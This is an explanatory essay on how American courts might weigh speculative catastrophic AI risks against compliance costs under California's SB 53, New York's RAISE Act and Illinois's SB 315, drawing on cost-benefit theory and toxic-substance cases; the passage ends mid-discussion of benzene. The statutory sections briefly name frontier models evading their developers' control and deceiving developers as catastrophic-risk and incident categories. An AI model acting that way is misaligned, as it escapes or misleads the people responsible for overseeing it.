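# Can courts weigh speculative catastrophic AI harms against concrete economic burdens?

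## Frontier AI safety laws and how they reach the courts

Frontier AI safety laws require developers of the most capable AI models to plan for, disclose or report risks of very large harm. Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, had enacted such laws by July 2026. The disasters these laws address, such as a mass-casualty attack with a weapon that an AI model helped to design, have not happened and may never happen, but a handful of identifiable firms bear the laws' costs now. A firm that objects to those costs can ask a court to strike a law down, and people who think the laws are too weak can ask a court to stop a developer directly. In both kinds of case, the judge must consider a harm whose probability is small, unknown or disputed, with little or no record of past cases. Lawyers call such a harm speculative, usually as a reason to disregard it.

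No body of law deals specifically with AI catastrophes. American courts have developed their approach to uncertain harm in cases about toxic chemicals, nuclear plants, climate change and speech. European courts have gone further in letting governments act before the science is settled.

### What the three statutes require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a less strict successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first of these laws to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,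 *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

All three cover the same small group of developers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

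California's SB 53, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer determines whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds to them, how it protects the model's weights (its numerical parameters) from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. Before releasing a new model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, in which large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The law prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the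 developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

New York and Illinois adopted this structure, with variations, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
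| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Each state shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table. New York and Illinois also bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the regulator's costs. The Illinois auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then publishes a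 summary and a redacted copy.

None of the three laws sets a ceiling on risk or lets an official block a release as too dangerous. Earlier versions went further. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and the original RAISE Act prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York also cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The remaining duties are mostly paperwork, but a large developer can be penalized for breaking its own published framework. If that framework promises to hold back any model above some danger threshold, releasing such a model would break the law.

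### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The three states define catastrophic risk in the same way, and the duties all refer to that definition. A risk must meet every element of it.

The risk must be foreseeable and material, but the statutes set no probability threshold for either term. It must come from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model, so a model that never leaves the company's own servers can qualify. That activity must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be its sole cause. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, not counting a fall in share value. All of the harm must arise from a single incident, so a wave of small frauds would not qualify, however large the total.

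The incident must also involve a frontier model behaving in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Here a person still decides to attack, and the model supplies skill that the person lacks.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Nobody need have intended the crime.
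- The model evades the control of its developer or user. This comes closest to alignment risk, the risk that an AI system pursues ends its developers and users did not intend.

The statute requires both the casualty and damage threshold and one of these behaviours, although the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists them together as if any one of them were enough. A model that evades its controls without harming anyone poses a catastrophic risk only if such an escape could foreseeably contribute to harm on the statutory scale. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible from other sources in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

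A court would find much more evidence for some of the three behaviours than for others. People have used chemical and biological weapons, and developers can test how much a model helps with making them. Evidence on cyberattacks has grown quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. No model is known to have escaped control and killed 50 people, so a state that had to defend each branch of the definition separately would find the loss-of-control branch the hardest to defend.

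The threshold for reporting incidents is lower. A "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control that injures even one person. It also includes a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no harm follows. Over time, these reports could supply some of the evidence that courts now lack.

### The federal government's opposition

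In an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), President Donald Trump argued against state AI laws. He said that 50 different regimes make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups, that some states force "ideological bias" into models, and that some regulate beyond their own borders. The argument about start-ups is weak against SB 53, whose heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The argument about borders is stronger, because a developer cannot easily publish one safety framework for Californians and another for everyone else.

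An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the president directed officials to oppose state AI laws in other ways. He told the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Secretary to publish a list of "onerous" ones, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, and called for a bill that would override such laws more broadly.

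The Attorney General set up the task force on 9 January 2026 through a Department of Justice staff memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In line with the order, the task force is expected to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are pre-empted (displaced) by existing federal regulations, or are otherwise unlawful.

Federal policy has since become less consistent. CSIS reports that after the Mythos release, the White House briefly considered government review of the most capable models before release, then settled on a voluntary scheme in June 2026. That same month, two House members, one from each party, published a draft bill that would bar states from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development for three years. The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft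 House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If a government lawyer called such risks fanciful in court, they would have to explain why federal officials and legislators were planning for them.

A CSIS analysis covering developments through June 2026 found no federal framework in place, and in July Levi and colleagues described the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws. No suit against SB 53, RAISE or SB 315 had drawn wide notice by early December 2026, though one may have been filed. The AI company xAI has sued Colorado and California, but over other AI statutes. Only SB 53 is in force so far, and potential challengers may be waiting for the New York and Illinois laws to take effect in January 2027.

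### Who has to prove what

The side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence of speculative harms usually is, so the burden can decide the case. Which side bears it depends on whether the court is reviewing a statute, reviewing an agency's rule, or hearing a suit against a developer.

Someone who challenges a statute must name the constitutional rule it violates, and the burden of proof depends on the rule. Under rational basis review, the default for economic regulation, the challenger must rule out every conceivable set of facts that would justify the law, and the state need not produce any evidence. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state laws that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce, the challenger must ordinarily show that the law's burden on that commerce clearly exceeds its supposed local benefits. If the law discriminates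 against out-of-state firms, the state must justify it. In free speech cases, heightened scrutiny usually requires the government to show a real harm and a law that fits it, though courts apply a milder test to some compulsory factual disclosures. The same prediction about AI could therefore be sufficient under one claim but not another. A pre-emption claim does not depend on the prediction, because the court decides only whether federal law leaves room for the state law.

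A developer would probably ask for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law until the case is decided. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that each side has the same burden of proof at that stage as at trial. A state that would have to prove the danger at trial must therefore have its evidence ready within weeks of the complaint.

Agency rules are likely to follow the statutes. New York's act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with power to write regulations, including additional reporting requirements, and the Federal Communications Commission could adopt the standard the president asked for. Challengers to a federal rule must show that it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and New York courts apply a similar test to state agencies. But an agency has to give reasons, which a legislature generally does not, and the court judges the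 rule on the reasons and evidence the agency had when it acted, not on justifications that government lawyers offer later.

In a suit against a developer, the plaintiff normally has to prove each element of the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, or more likely than not. A plaintiff could prove by that standard that a model carries a one percent chance of disaster, without showing that the disaster itself is likely, but would then have to persuade the judge that a one percent chance justifies the order requested. Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) describes a suit that four advocacy groups filed against five AI developers in November 2026. Those groups face a version of this task. The three statutes offer such plaintiffs little direct help. New York's and Illinois's expressly create no private right to sue over violations,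 and California's reserves its penalties for the attorney general. People who fear a catastrophe therefore have to rely mainly on older law, such as negligence or public nuisance.

An attorney general who enforces SB 53 has a much easier case to prove. If a developer fails to publish its framework, the state needs to prove only that failure, not the probability of a disaster. Legislatures can also shift the burden of proof by statute. Under SB 53's whistleblower provisions, once an employee shows by a preponderance of the evidence that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. California did not create a comparable shift for catastrophic risk.

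### Weighing harms and reviewing someone else's weighing

Courts also differ in how much of the judgment they make themselves. Suppose a hypothetical law costs developers $50 million a year and removes a small annual chance of a $100 billion disaster. Qualified experts could defend putting that chance at one in a thousand or one in a million. At one in a thousand, the law prevents an average loss of $100 million a year, which is more than it costs. At one in a million, the benefit is only $100,000 a year, far less than the law costs.

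A judge who weighs the harms directly has to choose between those experts or find a way to decide without a number. This is roughly what happens in a suit to stop a developer, where no legislature has weighed the harms and the judge compares what each side stands to lose. A judge reviewing a statute on a rational basis has the much easier job of asking whether a reasonable legislator could have believed the higher figure. For an agency rule, the judge asks whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected a federal agency's decision to drop a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags, because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court sent the question back to the agency without deciding how many lives airbags would save.

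A court defers when it accepts another body's judgment on a matter it could have decided itself. The argument for deferring to legislatures is that they can hold hearings, they answer to voters, and they can amend a law that turns out badly. But a court can check little about a prediction that nobody can test, and a government could defend almost any burden by naming a large enough disaster. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of a statute and instead decide for themselves what it means, although they still review the agency's factual predictions leniently.

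In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature expressed "concern" that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, and cited legislative testimony and an expert report that Newsom had commissioned. It did not estimate how likely a disaster is or how much the law would reduce the chance. It also noted that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so the state can argue that the law costs these firms little, while a challenger can argue that it adds little. The findings are probably more than California needs on rational basis review, but under heightened scrutiny its lawyers would have to bring evidence from outside the statute.

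## What it means to weigh a small chance of catastrophe

If California had to defend SB 53 with evidence, its opponents would probably call the danger speculative. They could mean that the harm has a low probability, that nobody knows its probability, that experts dispute whether it could happen at all, or that it lies far in the future. Courts tend not to distinguish these meanings, but a harm can be speculative in one sense and not in the others, and each sense requires different evidence.

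### Four meanings of "speculative"

Scientists know the probability of some rare disasters fairly well. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of federal appeals judge Richard Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe*, reports that an asteroid one or two kilometres wide hits the Earth once every 100,000 to one million years. Astronomers estimate this from the objects they track and the traces of past impacts, and nobody doubts that such an impact would kill people. Averaged over time, asteroids of all sizes kill an estimated 1,000 to 10,000 people a year, almost all of them in the largest and rarest strikes. Low yearly probabilities also add up. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) points out that the Army Corps of Engineers put the yearly chance of a flood like the one that struck New Orleans in 2005 at 0.33%, which comes to almost 10% over thirty years.

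Bioterrorism is different because its probability is unknown and may not be low. Biologists understand how an engineered virus could spread and kill, but whether anyone releases one depends on people who hide their plans. Parson guessed that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack lay between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, a hundredfold range. Economists call this uncertainty rather than risk. Cass Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, explains that officials facing risk can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, while officials facing uncertainty can only list the outcomes. Under ignorance, which he considers rare, they cannot even list them.

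In other cases experts dispute the mechanism. Before a particle collider opened on Long Island in 2000, critics suggested it might create "strangelets", specks of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. This could happen only if strangelets were stable and negatively charged, and most physicists thought both very unlikely. If strangelets lack either property, the disaster is impossible rather than rare. Better physics could settle the dispute, but counting past accidents would not.

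How soon a catastrophe could happen is a separate question from how likely it is. Martin Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, describes methane deposits under the seabed that hold roughly as much carbon as all other fossil fuels combined. Warmer water could release the methane and speed up the warming. The mechanism has a real physical basis, but it would probably take centuries. The Jerusalem Post's *Panic & predictability* points out that a once-a-century tsunami, by contrast, is improbable in any given year but could arrive in the next one. People also misjudge how far off a harm is. In 2004 Posner dropped super-intelligent machines from his list of catastrophes because they seemed to need decades of further scientific advance, and by 2025 California had a statute on models that evade their developers' control.

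The AI risks in that statute are speculative in different ways. The mechanism is familiar for biological weapons and only the probability is unknown, while for loss of control experts dispute the mechanism too. Neither harm is clearly improbable. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The survey records opinions and does not measure the risk itself, but because of it a lawyer cannot simply assume that a speculative harm is unlikely.

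### The Hand formula

The standard way American judges think about uncertain harm comes from a case about a barge. On the afternoon of 3 January 1944, the attendant of the *Anna C* left it moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. The next day a tug crew shifted some lines, the barge broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs could have pumped it out and saved it, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame.

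Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for skipping a precaution if

B < P × L

The product P × L is the expected loss, which is the average loss if the same situation were repeated many times. Suppose a barge has a 1% chance of causing $100,000 of damage on a given day. The expected loss is $1,000, so the owner should pay an attendant $200 for the day but need not spend $5,000 on a second set of moorings. Hand used no figures, but he observed that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that an attendant must be able to go ashore sometimes. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours,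 unless there was an excuse for the absence.

The same arithmetic applies to much larger disasters. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, imagined a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century on average, or 2,500 a year. The calculation compares the cost of a precaution with the yearly average rather than the full death toll. A warning system would probably cost less than those yearly losses. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more lives but cost too much in most places.

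Hand's formula leaves out how well the precaution works. If a measure removes only a tenth of the danger, its cost should be less than a tenth of the expected loss. Parson notes that if nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however terrible the disaster. For a frontier safety law, a state would therefore have to consider the chance of a catastrophe both with and without the law.

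### A break-even calculation

An official who cannot estimate those probabilities can work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, calls this break-even analysis and describes it as standard practice in federal agencies. The required cut in the yearly probability of a catastrophe is the yearly cost divided by the loss from the catastrophe.

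The table applies this to the hypothetical law that costs $50 million a year. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for SB 53 or any other statute. Each death counts as $10 million, about the value American agencies use. This sets aside the objection that lives can't be compared with money.

| Loss if the disaster happens | Cut in the yearly probability at which the law breaks even |
|---|---|
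| 51 deaths ($510 million) | 9.8 percentage points |
| $1 billion | 5 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.05 percentage points (1 in 2,000) |
| $1 trillion | 0.005 percentage points (1 in 20,000) |
| Death of all 8 billion people ($80,000 trillion) | about 1 in 1.6 billion |

The top two rows are roughly at the statutory threshold for a catastrophic risk. To break even on disasters of that size, the law would have to prevent one every ten or twenty years, which is a lot to expect from published frameworks and incident reports. The economic case for such a law therefore depends mostly on disasters far larger than the statutory minimum, where a modest effect is enough. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% and the law reduces it by a tenth, or 0.1 percentage points, the law breaks even at a loss of $50 billion.

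### The argument for counting tiny probabilities

Posner and Weitzman both argued that governments spend too little thought on improbable disasters. Their reasoning, applied to a safety law, needs four premises:

1. The probability of the catastrophe is above zero, and people can reason about its size even without good data.
2. Multiplying probability by loss remains the right method when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous.
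3. The law would reduce the overall danger.
4. The law would cost less than the expected loss it removes.

Weitzman's main contribution concerns the tail of a probability distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes nobody has observed. As outcomes get worse, their probabilities shrink exponentially or faster in a thin tail and more slowly in a fat one. Weitzman drew one curve of each kind for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, setting both to give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is then less than one in a million on the thin-tailed curve and 1.4% on the fat-tailed curve, about 20,000 times as high.

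Ordinary data cannot show which curve is right, because the two nearly agree wherever there are data. Yet the choice between them can decide the policy. If damage grows faster than probability shrinks, the worst outcomes account for most of the expected loss, and an analyst who excludes them as too remote omits most of that loss. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that we should expect fat tails whenever experience is too limited to establish how a system behaves. That condition applies to frontier AI at least as much as to the climate.

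The size of the loss can be just as uncertain as its probability. In a widely used climate model that Weitzman criticized, 10°C of warming reduces world output by 19%. Spread over two centuries, that loss amounts to growth of 1.9% a year instead of 2%. An analyst who assumes such mild damage will find that catastrophe hardly matters, almost regardless of its probability.

### When nobody can defend a number

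Critics of the first premise reply that a made-up probability is worse than none. Parson shows how much the choice of probability affects the result in Posner's analysis of the Long Island collider. Posner's figures put the collider's benefits $400 million above its costs, excluding the risk that it destroys the Earth. He valued that risk at $500 million, so the project fails the cost-benefit test. With a lower probability from a different team of physicists, the risk is valued at only $10 million and the project passes. Both probabilities were loose upper bounds. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling raised a similar doubt about using cost-benefit analysis where the probabilities are unknowable, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005).

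Break-even analysis answers part of this objection, because officials only have to judge whether the true value is above or below a threshold, not estimate it exactly. Sunstein suggests looking for a lower or upper bound on the benefit. If even the lower bound exceeds the cost, the rule is justified. Without useful bounds, officials can compare the benefit with something agencies have already valued, such as a statistical life. If they have neither bounds nor a comparison, they can at least state what would have to be true for the rule to be worth its cost, so that opponents can challenge a specific assumption.

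Daniel Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, argues that officials who cannot estimate a risk may not be able to bound it either, and that they have a poor record on unlikely disasters. He notes that they failed to foresee that terrorists would use airliners as weapons and that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown. He also warns against asking only whether the benefit will probably exceed the cost. For example, a $50 million law might have a 90% chance of saving $10 million a year and a 10% chance of saving $1 billion. It will probably lose money, but it is worth having because its average saving is $109 million. A judge used to deciding what is more likely than not could easily get this wrong.

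In some cases, Farber prefers that an agency instead survey a broad group of experts in a structured way, or score each policy by a weighted average of its best and worst expected results. But the choice of weights depends on how much risk a society will accept, which is one more reason for courts to defer to legislatures.

### When the stakes swamp every cost

The second premise leads to a stranger difficulty, because when a possible loss is enormous, even a tiny reduction in its probability can justify a safety law. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued similarly that a person should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. In the last row of the table, the law's benefits cover its costs if it cuts the yearly chance of human extinction by one in 1.6 billion. No evidence could confirm or rule out that a reporting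 requirement does that, so at this scale the calculation no longer separates good laws from useless ones.

Weitzman reached a mathematical version of this problem, which he called the dismal theorem. An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and in his model its value rises without limit as a catastrophe pushes consumption towards zero. With a fat tail, the probabilities of those outcomes do not shrink fast enough to offset the rise. The expected value of a dollar set aside for the worst case therefore becomes infinite, which seems to imply that society should give up almost everything for protection. William Nordhaus, a climate economist, replied that the result holds only when fat tails are combined with strong aversion to risk. Weitzman avoided the infinity by putting a finite value on the survival of civilization, but his answer then depends heavily on that value.

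One approach is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. The Harvard physicist Gary Feldman told The Harvard Crimson that the strangelet risk was so close to zero that weighing it against benefits did not help. Such a cut-off is easy to apply but hard to justify. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) objects to the reassurance some physicists drew from an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the collider risk. With about six billion people alive at the time, that bound still allowed an expected loss of 120 lives. Posner tried a compromise, valuing each life at a hundredth of the usual figure when the chance of death was below one in a million, but Parson found none of his reasons persuasive.

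A better reply is to demand some evidence of a mechanism before multiplying probability by harm, and to compare dangers with each other. Ian Martin and Pindyck (2014) point out in *Averting Catastrophes* that society faces many possible catastrophes, so it cannot judge each one in isolation. Even if preventing any one of them would be worth the cost, preventing all of them might not be. Someone who asks a court to accept a huge burden to prevent one remote disaster should be able to explain why that is a better use of the money than preventing the others.

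AI may not raise Pascal's problem in its pure form, since many experts put the risk at one percent or more. The economist Jones shows how far ordinary assumptions go, without any value placed on future generations. If *s* is the share of national income worth spending on reducing the risk, then in his model

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

He assumes a 1% risk and values a person's remaining life at 180 times their yearly consumption. He also assumes that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size. Multiplying these (0.01 × 180 × 0.01) gives 1.8%, so spending nearly 2% of national income could be justified. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a higher figure, at least 10% of consumption every year, even for the lowest expert estimates.

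A $50 million compliance bill is trivial next to such sums, but the results depend on whether the spending works. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of national income, according to Gilson (2026). In about a third of the simulations, the best level was zero because the risk was negligible or the spending did too little to reduce it. A state that relies on this kind of argument would therefore need evidence that its law reduces the danger, as well as evidence that the danger is large.

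### Risks and losses on the other side

Safety rules can also cause harm. The science writer Ron Bailey, whom Econlib quotes, used Weitzman's reasoning to argue that if a small chance of climate catastrophe counts, so does a small chance that a government's response causes a catastrophe. A strict AI rule might slow careful developers while careless ones catch up. An outside audit gives more people access to sensitive material, and a detailed public report on a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker.

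Courts should count these risks in the same calculation, since what matters is the law's net effect on the danger. But a challenger needs a mechanism and some evidence to show that a possible side effect outweighs the law's benefit. The three state laws reduce the most obvious of these risks by letting developers redact what they publish, while a ban on new models would create much larger ones.

Lost innovation is harder to dismiss, because the benefits at stake could also be enormous. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risks, since regulation would impede extraordinary benefits. In a slide presentation, Jones (2025) asked what one-time chance of killing everyone a society should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. Under one common assumption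 about how much people value extra wealth, the answer was 33%. When he assumed that people gain less from each further increase in wealth, it fell to 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, the answer under the second assumption rose to about 25%, because a death from a cancer that AI would have cured is as much a loss as a death caused by AI.

These results concern a choice between developing AI and not developing it. SB 53 does not force that choice. It requires frameworks and reports, which probably delay a cure for cancer by very little, if at all. Delay also differs from extinction because later generations can still benefit from a late cure, although patients who die waiting for it cannot.

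The argument about innovation also changes what each side has to prove. A developer can document its compliance costs with invoices and staff hours. If it also claims that the law will deprive society of a medical breakthrough, it is asking the court to count a harm that is years away, has an unknown probability, and depends on a disputed mechanism. A judge who refuses to count a speculative disaster in the state's favor would need a good reason to count that loss in the developer's favor.

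## Toxic risks: how much proof courts have required

Judges have compared documented costs with unproved dangers before, mostly in cases about toxic substances. Between 1975 and 1991, American courts decided how much evidence the government needed before it could restrict asbestos, lead and benzene. The parties agreed that large doses were harmful but disagreed about smaller ones. The outcome often depended as much on the wording of the statute as on the science.

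### Fibres in Lake Superior

Reserve Mining Company processed low-grade iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste rock into Lake Superior every day. Duluth and several other towns took their drinking water from the lake. The federal government sued in 1972 over ordinary water pollution. In June 1973 the plaintiffs also claimed that the waste contained fibres identical or nearly identical to amosite, a type of asbestos. The plant released fibres into the air of Silver Bay as well, and workers who inhale asbestos have unusually high rates of several cancers.

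A district judge heard 139 days of evidence and ordered the plant to stop its discharges at once, which in effect closed it. Reserve appealed, and in *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), five federal appeals judges on the Eighth Circuit reviewed the medical evidence at length.

The evidence that the water was dangerous was thin. Asbestos workers had two to three times the expected rate of gastrointestinal cancer, and some doctors suspected that the workers had coughed up fibres and swallowed them. No human study had tested whether drinking the fibres was dangerous, and experiments on rats gave conflicting results about whether fibres could pass through the gut wall. One expert calculated that a Duluth resident swallowed about two-thirds as many fibres in 18 years as an asbestos worker did in four. But he assumed twice the concentration that the trial court had found in the water, so using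 the court's figure would halve his result.

The trial judge had also commissioned a study of tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years. Irving Selikoff, the plaintiffs' main medical witness, testified beforehand that he would conclude there was no danger so far if the tissue did not contain appreciable quantities of the fibres. The researchers found virtually none. The plaintiffs then argued that the samples were too small to be conclusive. The appeals judges agreed that the study did not prove the water safe, but they counted it as strong evidence that there was no emergency.

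Arnold Brown, a doctor whom the court had appointed as a neutral expert, said he could not scientifically predict that anyone would get cancer. But as a physician, he could not accept a known human carcinogen in people's drinking water when nobody knew what level was safe.

The Eighth Circuit found that the plaintiffs had not shown that harm was more likely than not, but they did not have to. The federal water pollution statute covered discharges "endangering" health, and the judges read that word to include potential harm. An "acceptable but unproved medical theory" was therefore enough to make the discharge illegal.

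The judges did not think the evidence justified closing the plant immediately. Reserve had invested more than $350 million, employed 3,367 people in 1970 and produced about 12% of the country's iron ore. The steelworkers' union argued that long unemployment might damage families' health more certainly than the water would, and the judges thought this argument had some merit. They gave Reserve, which had offered to spend $243 million on alterations, a reasonable time to switch to dumping its waste on land. If Minnesota refused to approve a site, the company would have a year to shut down. Reserve had to start reducing its air emissions promptly, because the evidence that inhaled fibres cause cancer was stronger. Either side could ask for a new timetable if the science changed.

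The judges therefore considered the probability of harm twice. A low probability was enough for them to act, but it also limited how drastic the order could be. This approach lets a court avoid an all-or-nothing choice, but it causes some delay. The final federal deadline for ending the lake disposal was 15 April 1980, according to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency*, so Duluth waited five years after winning.

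A later appeal, summarized in ELR's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976), shows how much the wording mattered. Reserve's state permit prohibited "material adverse effects" on the water. The trial judge thought a reasonable medical concern was such an effect, but the appeals court disagreed. It upheld the company's fines only because the waste had discoloured the lake.

### Leaded petrol and the meaning of "endanger"

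In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to regulate any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Ethyl Corporation and other manufacturers sued. Two of three judges on a D.C. Circuit appeals panel sided with them, but the full court reversed that result by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1976).

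Lead is poisonous at high concentrations, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorb lead from food, and some children eat flakes of old paint. Lead in the blood does the same harm whatever its source, so nobody could isolate the harm from exhaust. The EPA relied on a collection of imperfect studies. Women who lived 3.7 metres from a highway had about a third more lead in their blood than women who lived farther away. Volunteer prisoners breathed heavily leaded air for 18 weeks, and their average blood lead rose from about 20 to 37 micrograms per 100 grams, just below the EPA's warning level of 40.

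Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, held that "endanger" means something less than actual harm, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. Ethyl argued that the harm must at least be probable, but Wright refused to set any fixed probability. He wrote that danger consists of "probability and severity", so a small risk of a great harm can qualify, as can a large risk of a lesser one. This is close to the P × L side of the Hand formula, although Wright did no multiplication and left the cost of precautions out of his definition. He cited *Reserve Mining* as support, but that decision had borrowed from his own dissent from the earlier panel ruling against the EPA.

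Wright allowed the EPA to draw conclusions from suspected relationships, trends and "theoretical projections from imperfect data", as long as it justified them rationally, but not to act on "hunches or wild guesses". The case did not test the limits of this standard, because the EPA had found a "significant" risk and Wright considered its evidence firmer than the evidence in *Reserve Mining*.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who wrote the main dissent, argued that the only convincing proof of future harm is past harm, and that half a century of leaded petrol should have caused some. Wright replied that emissions had been at their current level for only 15 to 20 years and that everyone breathed them, which left no unexposed group for comparison. Wilkey's rule would prevent a government from acting against any kind of disaster until one had happened.

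His complaint about procedure was stronger. Every federal department that commented on the EPA's first two health reports criticized them. The agency then issued its final rule with a third report that relied on new studies. Few outsiders had a chance to examine those studies, and none knew which ones the agency would use. Judge George MacKinnon, who dissented separately, would have sent the rule back for comment. He accepted that the statute was precautionary but thought the danger must have a "demonstrable basis in fact".

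The majority judges disagreed about how closely courts should examine science. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought that review of technical evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was dangerously unreliable, and that courts should make agencies follow procedures that expose their reasoning to scientists and the public. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges should show restraint but not abdicate their role, and must learn enough to recognize an irrational decision.

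Later evidence supported the EPA. As refiners used less lead between 1976 and 1980, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. Judges rarely get such a clear check on a prediction, and if a law prevents a one-time catastrophe, they may never learn that it did.

### Benzene and the significant-risk threshold

Benzene, which is found in petrol and used to make many chemicals, causes leukaemia in workers exposed to high concentrations. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. OSHA had not found that exposure at 10 ppm had ever caused leukaemia. Its general policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

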